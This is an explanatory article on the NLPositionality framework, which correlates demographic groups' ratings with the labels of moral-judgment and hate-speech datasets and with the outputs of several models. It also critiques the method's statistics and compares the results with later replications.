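# NLPositionality: measuring whose judgments language datasets and models agree with

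## What the framework measures and how it works

NLPositionality is a method for measuring whose judgments a language dataset's labels, or a language model's outputs, agree with. Santy, Liang and colleagues introduced it in *NLPositionality* (2023). Volunteers from many countries rate a sample of already labeled items. The researchers then sort the volunteers into demographic groups and calculate how closely each group's ratings match the existing labels, or a model's outputs for the same items. In the two tasks they tried, the match was mostly closest for Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

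To build a hate speech classifier, researchers might collect several thousand sentences, recruit people to mark each one as hateful or not, and train a model to reproduce the marks. Whether a sentence is hateful is a matter of human judgment, so the classifier learns the judgments of those particular people. It also reflects the researchers' earlier choices, such as the language, the source of the text and the pool of annotators. Documentation may cover some of these choices but rarely covers all of them, and many commercial models expose only their outputs. Santy and colleagues therefore compare datasets' labels and models' outputs with the answers of people whose backgrounds they know.

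### Positionality and design bias

A person's positionality is the perspective they hold because of their identity, background and experience, including their nationality, skin colour, political views and life history. The concept comes from feminist theories of knowledge. Qualitative researchers use it in their publications to describe their own position in relation to the people they study, so that readers can take it into account.

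Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, extended the idea of positionality from people to models. They define model positionality as "the social and cultural position of a model" relative to the data scientist who builds it, the annotators who label its training data, and the users who rely on it. An annotation is one person's label or rating of one item. When annotations conflict, developers often keep only the most common answer, so the model learns from that answer alone, even if only a slight majority chose it. Santy and colleagues extended the term to datasets, reasoning that labels already reflect a perspective before anyone trains a model on them.

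The two teams differ on how to find that perspective. Cambo and Gergle use labelling behaviour, building a "fingerprint" for each annotator, a table that shows the topics of the texts the annotator gave each label. They build a model's fingerprint in the same way and can then see which annotators it most resembles, or cluster the annotators to find shared positions. They warn against starting from demographic groups, because members of a group may not judge alike. In one toxic-comment dataset they cite, women agreed with one another less than men did, and some models trained only on women's labels still made predictions closer to the men's.

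Santy and colleagues still start from demographic groups. They concede that demographics are a limited proxy for positionality and that attitudes or beliefs might capture it more reliably, but they present their choice as suitable for a first exploration. Results about age or nationality are also easier to act on than results about an unnamed cluster of annotators. Another option is to ask the annotators themselves, as Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) did in *Label from Somewhere*, where 30 crowd workers reflected on how their positions shaped their labels.

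Santy and colleagues want to detect design bias, a difference in how well a dataset or model works for different populations that results from its makers' choices. They give the hypothetical example of a toxicity filter. A researcher who was born in the United States and speaks English will probably begin with American English sentences. The resulting filter may work well for an American user but miss "presstitute", an insult for journalists used in India that combines "press" and "prostitute". This can happen even if nobody involved is prejudiced against Indians. The study did not test the word.

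Social bias, by contrast, exists in society before anyone builds a system, and a model picks it up from its data. NLPositionality gives the example of the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", which researchers have found in language models' representations of words. Its example of design bias is a captioning system that fails to understand women's voices. The paper takes the distinction from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on bias in computer systems and places design bias under what they called emergent bias. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, summarise the 1996 scheme in three parts: preexisting bias from society, technical bias from a system's construction, and emergent bias from its operation. Design bias fits the emergent category only loosely, because a maker's choice of training sentences looks at least as much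 like technical bias.

Murray-Rust and colleagues also object to the word "bias" because it implies deviation from a standard, which people who use the word often leave unstated. This objection mostly doesn't apply to NLPositionality as long as its numbers are read as agreement with a named group. It applies more when a reader goes from "these labels match group X more closely" to "this dataset works better for group X", which assumes that a system serves people well when it judges as they do. That assumption is plausible for a hate-speech filter, but the method does not test it.

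### The datasets and models

The study covered two tasks. In social acceptability, a person or model judges how acceptable an action is. In hate speech detection, the person or model judges whether a text abuses people for belonging to a group.

| Name | What it is | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | A 2020 dataset of everyday actions with people's judgments of them | Social acceptability |
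| Delphi | A 2021 research model that gives moral judgments on described situations | Social acceptability |
| Dynahate | A 2021 hate-speech dataset whose annotators wrote examples over several rounds | Hate speech |
| Perspective API | Google's service for scoring the toxicity of comments | Hate speech |
| Rewire API | A commercial hate-speech detector | Hate speech |
| HateRoBERTa | A 2022 research classifier from the ToxiGen project on implicit toxicity | Hate speech |
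| GPT-4 | OpenAI's general-purpose language model of 2023 | Both |

The team was partly examining its own work, because Maarten Sap co-authored Social Chemistry, and Ronan Le Bras and Jenny Liang co-authored Delphi.

GPT-4 had no training for either task, and the researchers gave it a written question with no worked examples. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* that the volunteers applied a narrow definition of hate speech, while GPT-4's instructions also covered rude, aggressive or unreasonable language. This difference in wording may explain some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and any group of volunteers about hate speech.

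All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models after GPT-4. The volunteers' ratings are still useful, because anyone can compare them with a newer model's output on the same texts. Brown and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Collecting the ratings

For each task, the researchers selected 300 instances (items to label) on which people might disagree. From Social Chemistry, they took only actions in the category "Controversial", for which the original annotators expected about half the public to agree. They balanced these across moral foundations, broad types of moral concern such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. From Dynahate, they used rounds 3 and 4, in which annotators had written implicit hate that is subtler and harder to detect. Half of that sample was labeled "hateful"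 and half was not, with the targeted groups equally represented.

Choosing contested items makes differences between groups easier to see, but the resulting scores describe agreement only on hard cases. Agreement over a whole dataset, including its easy items, could be quite different.

The raters came from LabintheWild, a website that runs online experiments with unpaid volunteers, who take part to learn something about themselves. Katharina Reinecke, one of the authors, described the site with Krzysztof Gajos in 2015. The authors preferred it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where most workers live in the United States or India. They also cite earlier studies, which Reinecke co-wrote, in which volunteers' data was at least as good as paid workers' data. Another reason was that an unpaid experiment can stay open for years at almost no cost.

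The social acceptability experiment opened in April 2022 under the title "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" The hate speech experiment followed in August, titled "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech? Let's find out!" Both experiments used the same steps.

1. The volunteer read a consent form, which warned of toxic or mature content, and agreed to take part.
2. The volunteer answered questions about background: the country they had lived in longest, their country of residence, age, native language, religion, education and ethnicity, and whether they had taken the test before. Only the first and last of these questions required an answer. The ethnicity question appeared only to people in the United States. The paper's list of questions omits gender, but its results include gender, and the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists gender among the attributes in the data.
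3. The volunteer read instructions. Those for hate speech followed Dynahate's definition and gave examples on both sides of the line. Swearing at a bad camera, for instance, is profane but targets no group of people.
4. The volunteer rated the items, 25 for social acceptability and 15 for hate speech according to the paper's text, although the instruction screen for hate speech promised 12. Actions received one of five ratings, from "It's very bad" through "It's okay" to "It's very good". Texts received "Hate speech", "Not sure" or "Not hate speech". A text box allowed an explanation.
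5. After each answer, the volunteer saw how an AI system had responded to the same item and how other participants from the same country had.
6. At the end, the volunteer could report technical problems or admit to cheating, and then saw how often their answers had matched those of the AI and those of people with the same background.

The comparison in step 5 is the volunteers' reward, so the experiment is free to run. Because of it, everyone who rated a second item had already seen a machine's rating of the first, along with ratings from other people in their country.

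The items shown varied between volunteers. About a third of each person's items were ones that nobody from their demographic had rated yet, which widens that group's coverage of the 300 instances. Another third were ones that someone from the group had already rated, which builds up several opinions on the same instance. The rest were spread evenly over the types of item.

By 25 May 2023 the two experiments had gathered 16,299 annotations from 1,096 annotators in 87 countries. The social acceptability experiment collected 11,294 annotations from 612 people, and the hate speech experiment collected 5,005 from 484. That comes to about 38 ratings per action but only about 17 per hate-speech text, across all groups of annotators. The average volunteer rated 18 actions or 10 texts, so many evidently stopped early or skipped items.

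Data collection continued after publication, and later papers give larger totals for the hate-speech half. Brown and colleagues counted 1,082 annotators on 299 texts, more than twice the published number of people. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, worked with 6,348 annotations from 505 raters, 97% of them from a single cultural zone. Their count is lower at least partly because they dropped everyone whose ethnicity was missing. LabintheWild asked only people in the United States about ethnicity, so the filter must have removed most of the international volunteers. Saakyan and colleagues also caution that the data identify sessions and that one person may have taken part in more than one, so every headcount here may include duplicates.

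### Computing the alignment score

The analysis first sorts the volunteer annotators into 49 groups under eight headings: country lived in longest, country of residence, education, ethnicity, gender, native language, age and religion. Each annotator belongs to several groups. There are too many countries to analyze separately, so the authors combine them into nine cultural spheres, which are clusters of countries with similar values taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They prefer these to continents because Asia, for example, would group Japan with Saudi Arabia. The spheres also contain odd groupings, such as India with Israel and the Philippines with Latin America.

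For each instance, the researchers then convert the answers to numbers and average the ratings from the group's members. The published means fit a scale from −2 for "very bad" to 2 for "very good", and Saakyan and colleagues give the hate-speech coding as 1 for hateful, 0 for unsure and −1 for not hateful. An average can hide disagreement within a group. For the action "Telling a woman what to do", the paper reports a mean of −0.33 among non-binary people, which it renders as "It's okay", with a variance of 4.33. The only answers on the five-point scale that give both figures are one "very bad", one "bad" and one "very good", so none of the three people said it was okay.

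The researchers then compare these averages with the dataset's labels or a model's outputs for the same instances. Social Chemistry has several original annotations per action, so its label is also a mean. For Delphi and the hate-speech classifiers they use the probability that the model assigns, and for GPT-4 the category it names. The measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, the alignment score:

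$$
r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}
$$

Here $g_i$ is the group's average rating of instance $i$, $y_i$ is the label or output for that instance, and $\bar g$ and $\bar y$ are their means over the instances the group rated. The score is 1 when the points $(g_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when $g_i$ and $y_i$ have no linear relation, and −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling straight line.

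An invented example with four actions and two groups shows what the score picks up.

| | Dataset label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Action 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average distance from label | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alignment score | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The labels deviate from their mean by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Group A's ratings deviate from their mean by 1, 1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each pair of deviations and adding the products gives 4, and the denominator is √4 × √5, or about 4.47, so the score is 0.89. Group B's deviations match the labels' deviations, so its score is exactly 1.

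Yet Group B is further from the dataset. It rates every action a full step lower, and it calls action 3 bad where the dataset labels it okay. Group A matches the dataset's rating on two of the four actions. Pearson's formula subtracts each side's mean before comparing, which removes any constant difference in severity. It also removes differences in how widely the ratings spread. The alignment score therefore reflects the order and relative spacing of judgments, but not their level.

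This matters most for hate speech, where a platform has to decide which posts to remove. A group that finds every post somewhat more hateful than the labels suggest could have a very high score and still want many more posts taken down. A high score is good evidence that a group and a dataset rank items similarly, but weaker evidence that they would lead to the same decisions.

Some correlations will look strong by chance, especially for groups with few ratings, and testing 49 groups makes this more likely. The authors therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Their strict threshold of 0.001 becomes 0.001 / 49, or about 0.0000204 (written as 2.04e-05 in the paper). A correlation gets an asterisk if the probability of one at least that strong, assuming no true relation, is below this threshold. The appendix lists these probabilities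 already multiplied by 49, so the threshold for them is 0.001. The correction accounts for the 49 groups but not for the eight sets of labels and outputs being compared, which bring the total to 392 correlations. An asterisk means only that a group's score differs from zero, not that it differs from another group's score.

Finally, the authors rank the groups under each heading by score. Beside each score they list the group's number of annotations and its Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much its members agree with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both matter when interpreting a rank. For hate speech, for example, the group that had lived longest in English-speaking countries supplied 4,025 annotations and the Baltic group supplied 54.

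## What the scores showed for moral judgments and hate speech

### Items that divided the volunteers

On a scale from −2 to 2, women gave the action "Telling a woman what to do" an average of −1.33, which is worse than "bad", while men gave it −0.38, which is closer to "okay". Christians gave "Going to church to practice your religion" an average of 1.33, compared with 0.00 from Buddhists and 0.05 from people with no religion. Volunteers aged 10 to 20 rated "Questioning your sexual orientation" at 0.88, and those aged 30 to 50 rated it at 0.

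Volunteers of different ethnicities or religions disagreed about some of the hate-speech texts. Asian, Black and Latino volunteers all called "Justice for yellow man lol" hate speech. White volunteers averaged 0.33, which Santy and colleagues report as "Not sure". However, the variance of 1.33 implies that two of them chose "Hate speech" and one chose "Not hate speech". Another text endorses a claim that gender equality is a "Zionist plot". Jewish volunteers rated it hateful, Muslim volunteers rated it not hateful, and Christian volunteers averaged 0.50.

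These averages come from very few people. Jewish volunteers supplied 144 ratings across all 300 texts and Muslims supplied 89, so each group's average for the "Zionist plot" text probably comes from one or two people. The women's figures for "Telling a woman what to do" would result from six raters if four answered "bad" and two "very bad". The alignment scores are based on more data because they use a group's ratings of every item it saw.

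### The main pattern

Both datasets agree most closely with volunteers whose longest residence was in an English-speaking country, a group that includes the United States, Britain, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. The table gives selected scores and the number of annotations behind each. Its country labels refer to where volunteers had lived longest.

| Group | Social Chemistry | Annotations | Dynahate | Annotations |
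|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 0.76 | 8,289 | 0.70 | 4,025 |
| Confucian | 0.75 | 528 | 0.47 | 154 |
| Baltic | 0.73 | 140 | 0.38 | 54 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 706 | 0.40 | 387 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.64 | 452 | 0.32 | 183 |
| West South Asia | 0.63 | 413 | 0.34 | 116 |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.56 | 426 | 0.36 | 139 |
| African-Islamic | 0.54 | 316 | 0.39 | 234 |
| Latin America | 0.45 | 281 | 0.39 | 65 |
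| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 7,338 | 0.70 | 3,622 |
| Other native languages | 0.62 | 2,157 | 0.46 | 1,020 |
| College | 0.74 | 4,489 | 0.66 | 2,383 |
| PhD | 0.65 | 709 | 0.48 | 359 |
| White | 0.73 | 3,102 | 0.69 | 1,831 |
| Asian | 0.66 | 1,160 | 0.57 | 644 |
| Black | 0.61 | 465 | 0.56 | 287 |
| Women | 0.74 | 4,368 | 0.63 | 2,357 |
| Men | 0.73 | 4,082 | 0.65 | 1,798 |
| Non-binary | 0.60 | 858 | 0.57 | 329 |

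Squaring the correlation between two sets of numbers gives the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For Social Chemistry, that share is about 58% with the English-speaking sphere's ratings and 20% with Latin America's. For Dynahate, it is 49% with native English speakers' ratings and 21% with everyone else's. People from the English-speaking sphere gave most of the ratings, 73% for actions and 80% for texts.

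The models' scores vary more.

| Group | Delphi | GPT-4, actions | Perspective | Rewire | HateRoBERTa | GPT-4, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Confucian | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Baltic | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Protestant Europe | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| African-Islamic | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
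| Latin America | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| White | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Asian | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Black | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Women | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Men | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Non-binary | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

On hate speech, most models have low scores with every large group. One likely reason is that Dynahate's annotators wrote the texts to fool a hate-speech detector (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). In the two rounds that NLPositionality sampled, about 28% of the entries fooled the detector of the time, and half were small rewrites of another entry that reversed its label, for example by changing the target. *Learning from the Worst*, the paper that describes Dynahate, also cites results for Perspective on HateCheck,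 a separate set of test cases. Perspective correctly classified 90% of the hateful cases but only 48% of the non-hateful ones. A detector that makes so many errors will tend to correlate poorly with any group's ratings, so Perspective's score of 0.33 with the English-speaking sphere is probably due more to its inaccuracy than to cultural differences.

Non-binary volunteers have the lowest score of the three genders on both datasets and for every model. They score 0.13 below the next-lowest gender on Social Chemistry and 0.06 below on Dynahate. They gave 329 ratings, about one per text, and their score of 0.21 with Perspective does not meet the paper's threshold for significance. Non-native English speakers also score below native speakers in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.01 with Perspective.

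### Where the published summary fits and where it does not

In their abstract, Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models agree mostly with "Western, White, college-educated, and younger populations". Their results support "college-educated" fairly well, but "Western" is too broad.

On Social Chemistry, the Confucian sphere (China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in this sample) and the Baltic sphere both score well above Protestant and Catholic Europe. The Baltic figure rests on only 140 ratings, fewer than one for every two actions, but the Confucian sphere has 528. The Confucian sphere also stays ahead when the authors group people by where they live now, scoring 0.68 against 0.63 for Protestant Europe and 0.53 for Catholic Europe. On Dynahate, the gap between English-speaking countries and everywhere else is even clearer. The other eight spheres score between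 0.32 and 0.47, with Catholic Europe the lowest. So both datasets skew towards English-speaking countries more than towards the West as a whole. The paper's introduction fits the results better when it describes the best-matched people as White, educated, young and from English-speaking countries.

The models' scores include more exceptions. Delphi's judgments match those of the Baltic sphere (0.72) more closely than those of the English-speaking sphere (0.61). GPT-4's judgments of actions match those of the English-speaking and Confucian spheres equally well, but its judgments of hate speech match those of the Confucian sphere more closely. Rewire's score is 0.39 with the African-Islamic sphere but 0.23 with Protestant Europe, which includes Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia.

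White volunteers have the highest score of the ethnic groups on both datasets, but this pattern doesn't hold across the models. White volunteers have the lowest score of the six ethnic groups on Perspective, which the authors call unexpected. GPT-4's hate-speech scores barely differ between Asian (0.39), White (0.38) and Black (0.37) volunteers. Newer models may behave differently. When Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini on the same project's ratings in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, they found scores of 0.66 for White annotators and 0.41 for Black annotators. Only people in the United States saw the ethnicity question, so all these figures compare people within that country.

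Santy and colleagues also write that Black, Latino and Native American people rank lowest among ethnic groups. This is true for Social Chemistry, but Latino volunteers have the second-highest score for Perspective (0.39), and Native American volunteers have the second-highest score for GPT-4's judgments of actions (0.64, from 103 ratings).

Among the education groups, college-educated volunteers have the highest agreement score in all eight comparisons, tying once with graduate-school volunteers. But agreement does not keep rising with education. People with PhDs score slightly lower than people with a high-school education on Social Chemistry (0.65 against 0.67) and much lower on Dynahate (0.48 against 0.60). According to the paper's text, people who attended professional school rank last in both tasks, but their Dynahate score of 0.61 is the second highest, after the college group's 0.66.

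Scores don't rise or fall steadily with age either. Volunteers aged 20 to 30 score highest on both datasets. On Social Chemistry, the score then falls to 0.62 for people in their forties and rises to 0.69 for people in their fifties. On Dynahate, people in their thirties score lowest (0.48, from 419 ratings), while people in their forties score 0.63, slightly above teenagers.

Several of the most striking exceptions rest on too few ratings to mean much:

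| Group | Compared with | Score | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of West South Asia | Dynahate | 0.77 | 21 |
| Residents of Baltic countries | GPT-4, texts | 0.75 | 14 |
| People aged 70–80 | GPT-4, texts | 0.85 | 24 |
| People aged 60–70 | GPT-4, texts | −0.18 | 19 |
| Pacific Islanders and Native Australians | Perspective | 0.65 | 27 |

The hate-speech experiment offered each volunteer at most 15 texts, so most of these totals could each have come from just two people. People who had lived longest in West South Asia, a larger group with 116 ratings, score 0.34 on Dynahate, less than half the figure for current residents. It is also hard to believe that GPT-4 disagrees with people in their sixties but agrees almost perfectly with people in their seventies. Santy and colleagues cite the West South Asian and Baltic results in their text as examples of high agreement with other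 populations, but do not give the number of ratings there.

### The datasets and their original annotators

Santy and colleagues observe that each dataset's labels agree with the judgments of people who resemble its original annotators, and infer that annotators' backgrounds contribute to a dataset's positionality. The creators of both datasets published details that allow a closer check.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) reports that 137 workers contributed to the Social Chemistry dataset. Of these, 89% were White, 55% were women, and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. About 44% had a bachelor's degree, and another 36% had some college education or an associate's degree. These demographics match the scores well for country, ethnicity and education, but less well for age. The largest group of workers was in its thirties, while volunteers in their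 thirties score 0.66, below those in their teens, twenties and fifties. Women score only 0.01 above men.

Dynahate had 20 annotators, of whom 70% were White, 70% were native English speakers and 60% were British. White volunteers and native speakers do score highest. Other traits fit badly:

- **Education:** 70% of the annotators had a master's or research degree, but volunteers with graduate degrees or PhDs score below the college group.
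- **Gender:** 65% were women, but men score slightly higher.
- **Age:** all of them were under 40, but volunteers in their thirties have the lowest score of any age group.
- **Country:** the annotators included Polish and Spanish people, but Catholic Europe, which contains both countries, has the lowest score of the nine spheres.

The resemblance is therefore mostly in language, country and ethnicity. Those traits overlap heavily in this sample, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters. The Confucian sphere also fits the explanation poorly, since its volunteers agree with Social Chemistry almost as closely as people from English-speaking countries do, although nearly all the original workers were long-term US residents.

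Even a perfect match would not rule out other causes. Forbes and colleagues wanted to record the norms of English-speaking North America, and took their situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short everyday stories. People familiar with that setting may read the situations as the workers did, regardless of who the workers are. The labels can also differ from the workers' own opinions, because one worker wrote a rule, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and the worker who labeled it had to record the judgment in the rule, even when they disagreed.

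Dynahate's labels depend on its guidelines too. Vidgen and colleagues excluded abuse of some groups, including men and White people, from their definition of hate. The volunteers' instructions did not mention this exclusion, so a volunteer could disagree with a label because of the rule rather than the annotator's background. In the rounds that NLPositionality sampled, other annotators checked the rewrites and the original texts that had fooled the detector, and an expert reviewed disputed entries. Language could also cause disagreement, because implicit hate in English slang is harder for non-native speakers to recognise. This would lower their scores even if they shared the annotators' values.

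Forbes and colleagues tested directly for demographic effects, using 400 rules, each labeled by 50 workers. Of the eight traits in their results table, only education was significantly associated with how good or bad a judgment workers recorded, and the coefficient was just 0.025. This is weak evidence against the annotator explanation, because the instruction to record someone else's judgment would hide personal differences, and a pool of mostly White Americans cannot show what annotators from elsewhere would have done. The public dataset omits the workers' demographics, although *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) obtained their gender, age and income from the dataset's creators. A stronger test, which Santy and colleagues did not run, would give the same items and guidelines to annotators from two countries and compare the scores of the resulting datasets.

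## How far the scores show whose judgments are reflected

The alignment scores show which group's judgments a dataset's labels match only if a higher score means closer agreement. But a group can also score higher by chance, or because more of its members contributed to its average.

### Testing the gap between two groups

The asterisks in NLPositionality's results mark scores that differ significantly from zero, so using them to compare groups can be misleading. Perspective's score of 0.29 with White volunteers has an asterisk and its higher score of 0.32 with Black volunteers does not, but the lower score is based on far more ratings. On Social Chemistry, the scores for White (0.73) and Asian (0.66) volunteers both have asterisks, but the 0.07 gap could still be due to chance.

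Steiger's Z, a test that the psychologist James Steiger published in 1980, applies to the gap itself. It compares two correlations that share a variable, which here is the dataset's labels or the model's outputs:

$$
Z = (z_1 - z_2)\sqrt{\frac{N-3}{2(1-s)}}, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_j}{1-r_j}
$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two groups' scores and $N$ is the number of items. The logarithm puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error hardly depends on their size. The term $s$ estimates how far the two scores move together by chance, and it depends on how closely the two groups' ratings correlate. If the groups rate alike, an unusual selection of items shifts both scores in the same direction, so a gap between the scores is stronger evidence of a real difference.

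Suppose two groups score 0.73 and 0.66 on the same 300 items. If their ratings correlate with each other at 0.7, the Z statistic for the difference between their scores is about 2.3, which passes the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. If their ratings correlate at only 0.5, Z is about 1.9 and falls just short. Santy and colleagues ranked the groups without such a test, so some of the smaller differences in rank may be due to chance.

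### Averages over few people

Even a significant gap may not reflect a difference in judgment. A group's average rating for an item depends partly on which members happened to rate it, and this noise pulls the group's correlation with anything else towards zero.

To see by how much, treat each rating as the group's shared view of the item plus the annotator's own deviation from it. Let $\rho$, the reliability of one annotator, be the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from the shared view. Averaging the ratings of $k$ people leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by $k$. The shared view then accounts for $\rho / (\rho + (1-\rho)/k)$ of the variance in the averages. Rearranging this and taking the square root gives the effect on the correlation:

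$$
\text{observed score} = \text{true score} \times \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}
$$

The true score is the correlation that the group would have if a very large number of its members rated every item.

Suppose several groups have identical views, with a true score of 0.77 and a reliability of 0.4. A group with 27 ratings per item would score about 0.75, a group with three would score 0.63, and a group with one would score 0.49. On Social Chemistry, volunteers from the English-speaking sphere gave about 27 ratings per action. The other eight spheres each gave between 140 and 706 ratings in total, or at most two or three per action. Noise alone could therefore produce a gap as wide as the one between the English-speaking sphere (0.76) and the African-Islamic sphere (0.54).

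The published results give some reason to suspect this. On Social Chemistry, the highest-scoring group under each of the eight demographic headings is also the group that gave the most ratings. On Dynahate, this is true under five of the eight.

But some small groups score high, including the Confucian and Baltic spheres on Social Chemistry. With a reliability of 0.4 and one rating per action, even a true score of 1 would give an observed score of 0.63, below the Baltic sphere's 0.73. Either the Baltic volunteers were more reliable than that or chance raised their score. Since reliability evidently varies and is unknown for the smallest groups, the formula cannot be used to correct the published scores.

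The formula also treats all disagreement within a group as noise, though some of it may reflect real differences in opinion. On Social Chemistry, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 0.51 for the English-speaking sphere and 0.20 for the African-Islamic sphere. A sphere that spans many countries may contain several distinct views. If so, adding volunteers would make its average more precise, but the average would still describe few of its members.

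### The same comparison on five datasets

If a gap between two groups is real, it should reappear when other people label other texts. Alipour and colleagues looked for such gaps in five datasets of offensive or hateful language, with 219,359 annotations in total. The datasets included NLPositionality's own hate-speech data and POPQUORN, whose annotators are representative of US adults by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions the annotators had answered, and correlated the models' answers with each group's average. They then used Steiger's Z to test whether the correlations differed between each pair of groups. They also redrew the annotations at random 1,000 times and recalculated the gap each time.

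Only the gap between White and Black annotators held in all five datasets. The table shows it for GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Annotations per item | White | Black | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 5.3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| NLPositionality | 14.8 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.34 |
| POPQUORN | 8.1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
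| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

Other gaps disappeared or changed direction. Both models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In that corpus they also agreed more with Hispanic annotators than with White annotators, but in two other datasets they agreed more with White annotators. In NLPositionality's data, the intervals for the differences between Asian and White annotators and between men and women include zero.

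The White–Black gap is less certain when each group is represented by its majority vote instead of its average. Gemini's interval on NLPositionality's data then includes zero, running from −0.03 to 0.27. White annotators also outnumber Black annotators in every dataset, by about two to one in Annotators with Attitudes and twenty to one in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and Steiger's Z does not adjust for this. The gap is widest in NLPositionality and POPQUORN, which have the most annotations per item and therefore the steadiest White averages, but noise would also produce this pattern.

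Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual annotations, which avoids the problem of averaging. The outcome was whether the model chose exactly the same label as the annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. The odds of a match were about 7% lower for Black annotators than for White annotators, and about 16% lower for Asian annotators. The racial gap remains, but it is small and no longer specific to Black annotators. The regression's pseudo-R², a rough counterpart to the share of variation explained, was only 0.015. That figure includes differences between the datasets, so gender and ethnicity explain even less.

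The researchers then added three possible confounders:

- **Difficulty:** how widely all annotators' labels for the item were spread.
- **Sensitivity:** how offensive the annotator found the item compared with others who rated it.
- **Agreement:** how close the annotator's label was to the average of their own gender or ethnic group.

Adding these and the annotator's own label to the regression raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213. Demographic differences remained, with the odds of a match now about 11% lower for Black annotators and 12% lower for Asian annotators than for White ones. A small difference in favour of men became clearer.

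Alipour and colleagues conclude that the confounders account for more of the variation than demographics do. This is true of the regression, but part of the result is unavoidable, because a model gives one answer per item and cannot match everyone when annotators disagree. A text that divides Black and White annotators also counts as difficult, so the difficulty measure can absorb some of the demographic difference. The persistence of the racial coefficients is therefore more informative than the jump in the pseudo-R².

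### Conflicting results from single datasets

Earlier studies of single datasets seem to disagree about which groups models match. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with POPQUORN's annotators on the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. It measured the distance between a model's rating and a group's average, which, unlike a correlation, also captures whether the model is consistently harsher or more lenient than the group. All nine models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian annotators on both tasks. Most were slightly closer to women on politeness, but only one showed a significant gender difference on offensiveness.

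*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used the same dataset with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found no significant effect of gender. On offensiveness, its results largely agree with those of Alipour and colleagues, who nevertheless treat the finding as a contradiction. On politeness, its estimates also put both models slightly closer to women, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, though the difference was not significant.

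Schäfer and colleagues provide better evidence on race because they compared the models with individual annotators rather than group averages. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' than from White annotators', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. On politeness, the differences were 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude. They found no significant difference for Asian annotators. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, or roughly 0.4 points over 40 years. This gives some support to NLPositionality's finding about younger people.

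Education mattered only for politeness, where both models' ratings were furthest from those of people who had not finished high school. That group gave 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings. Schäfer and colleagues caution that all their demographic variables together explain little of the distance between models and annotators.

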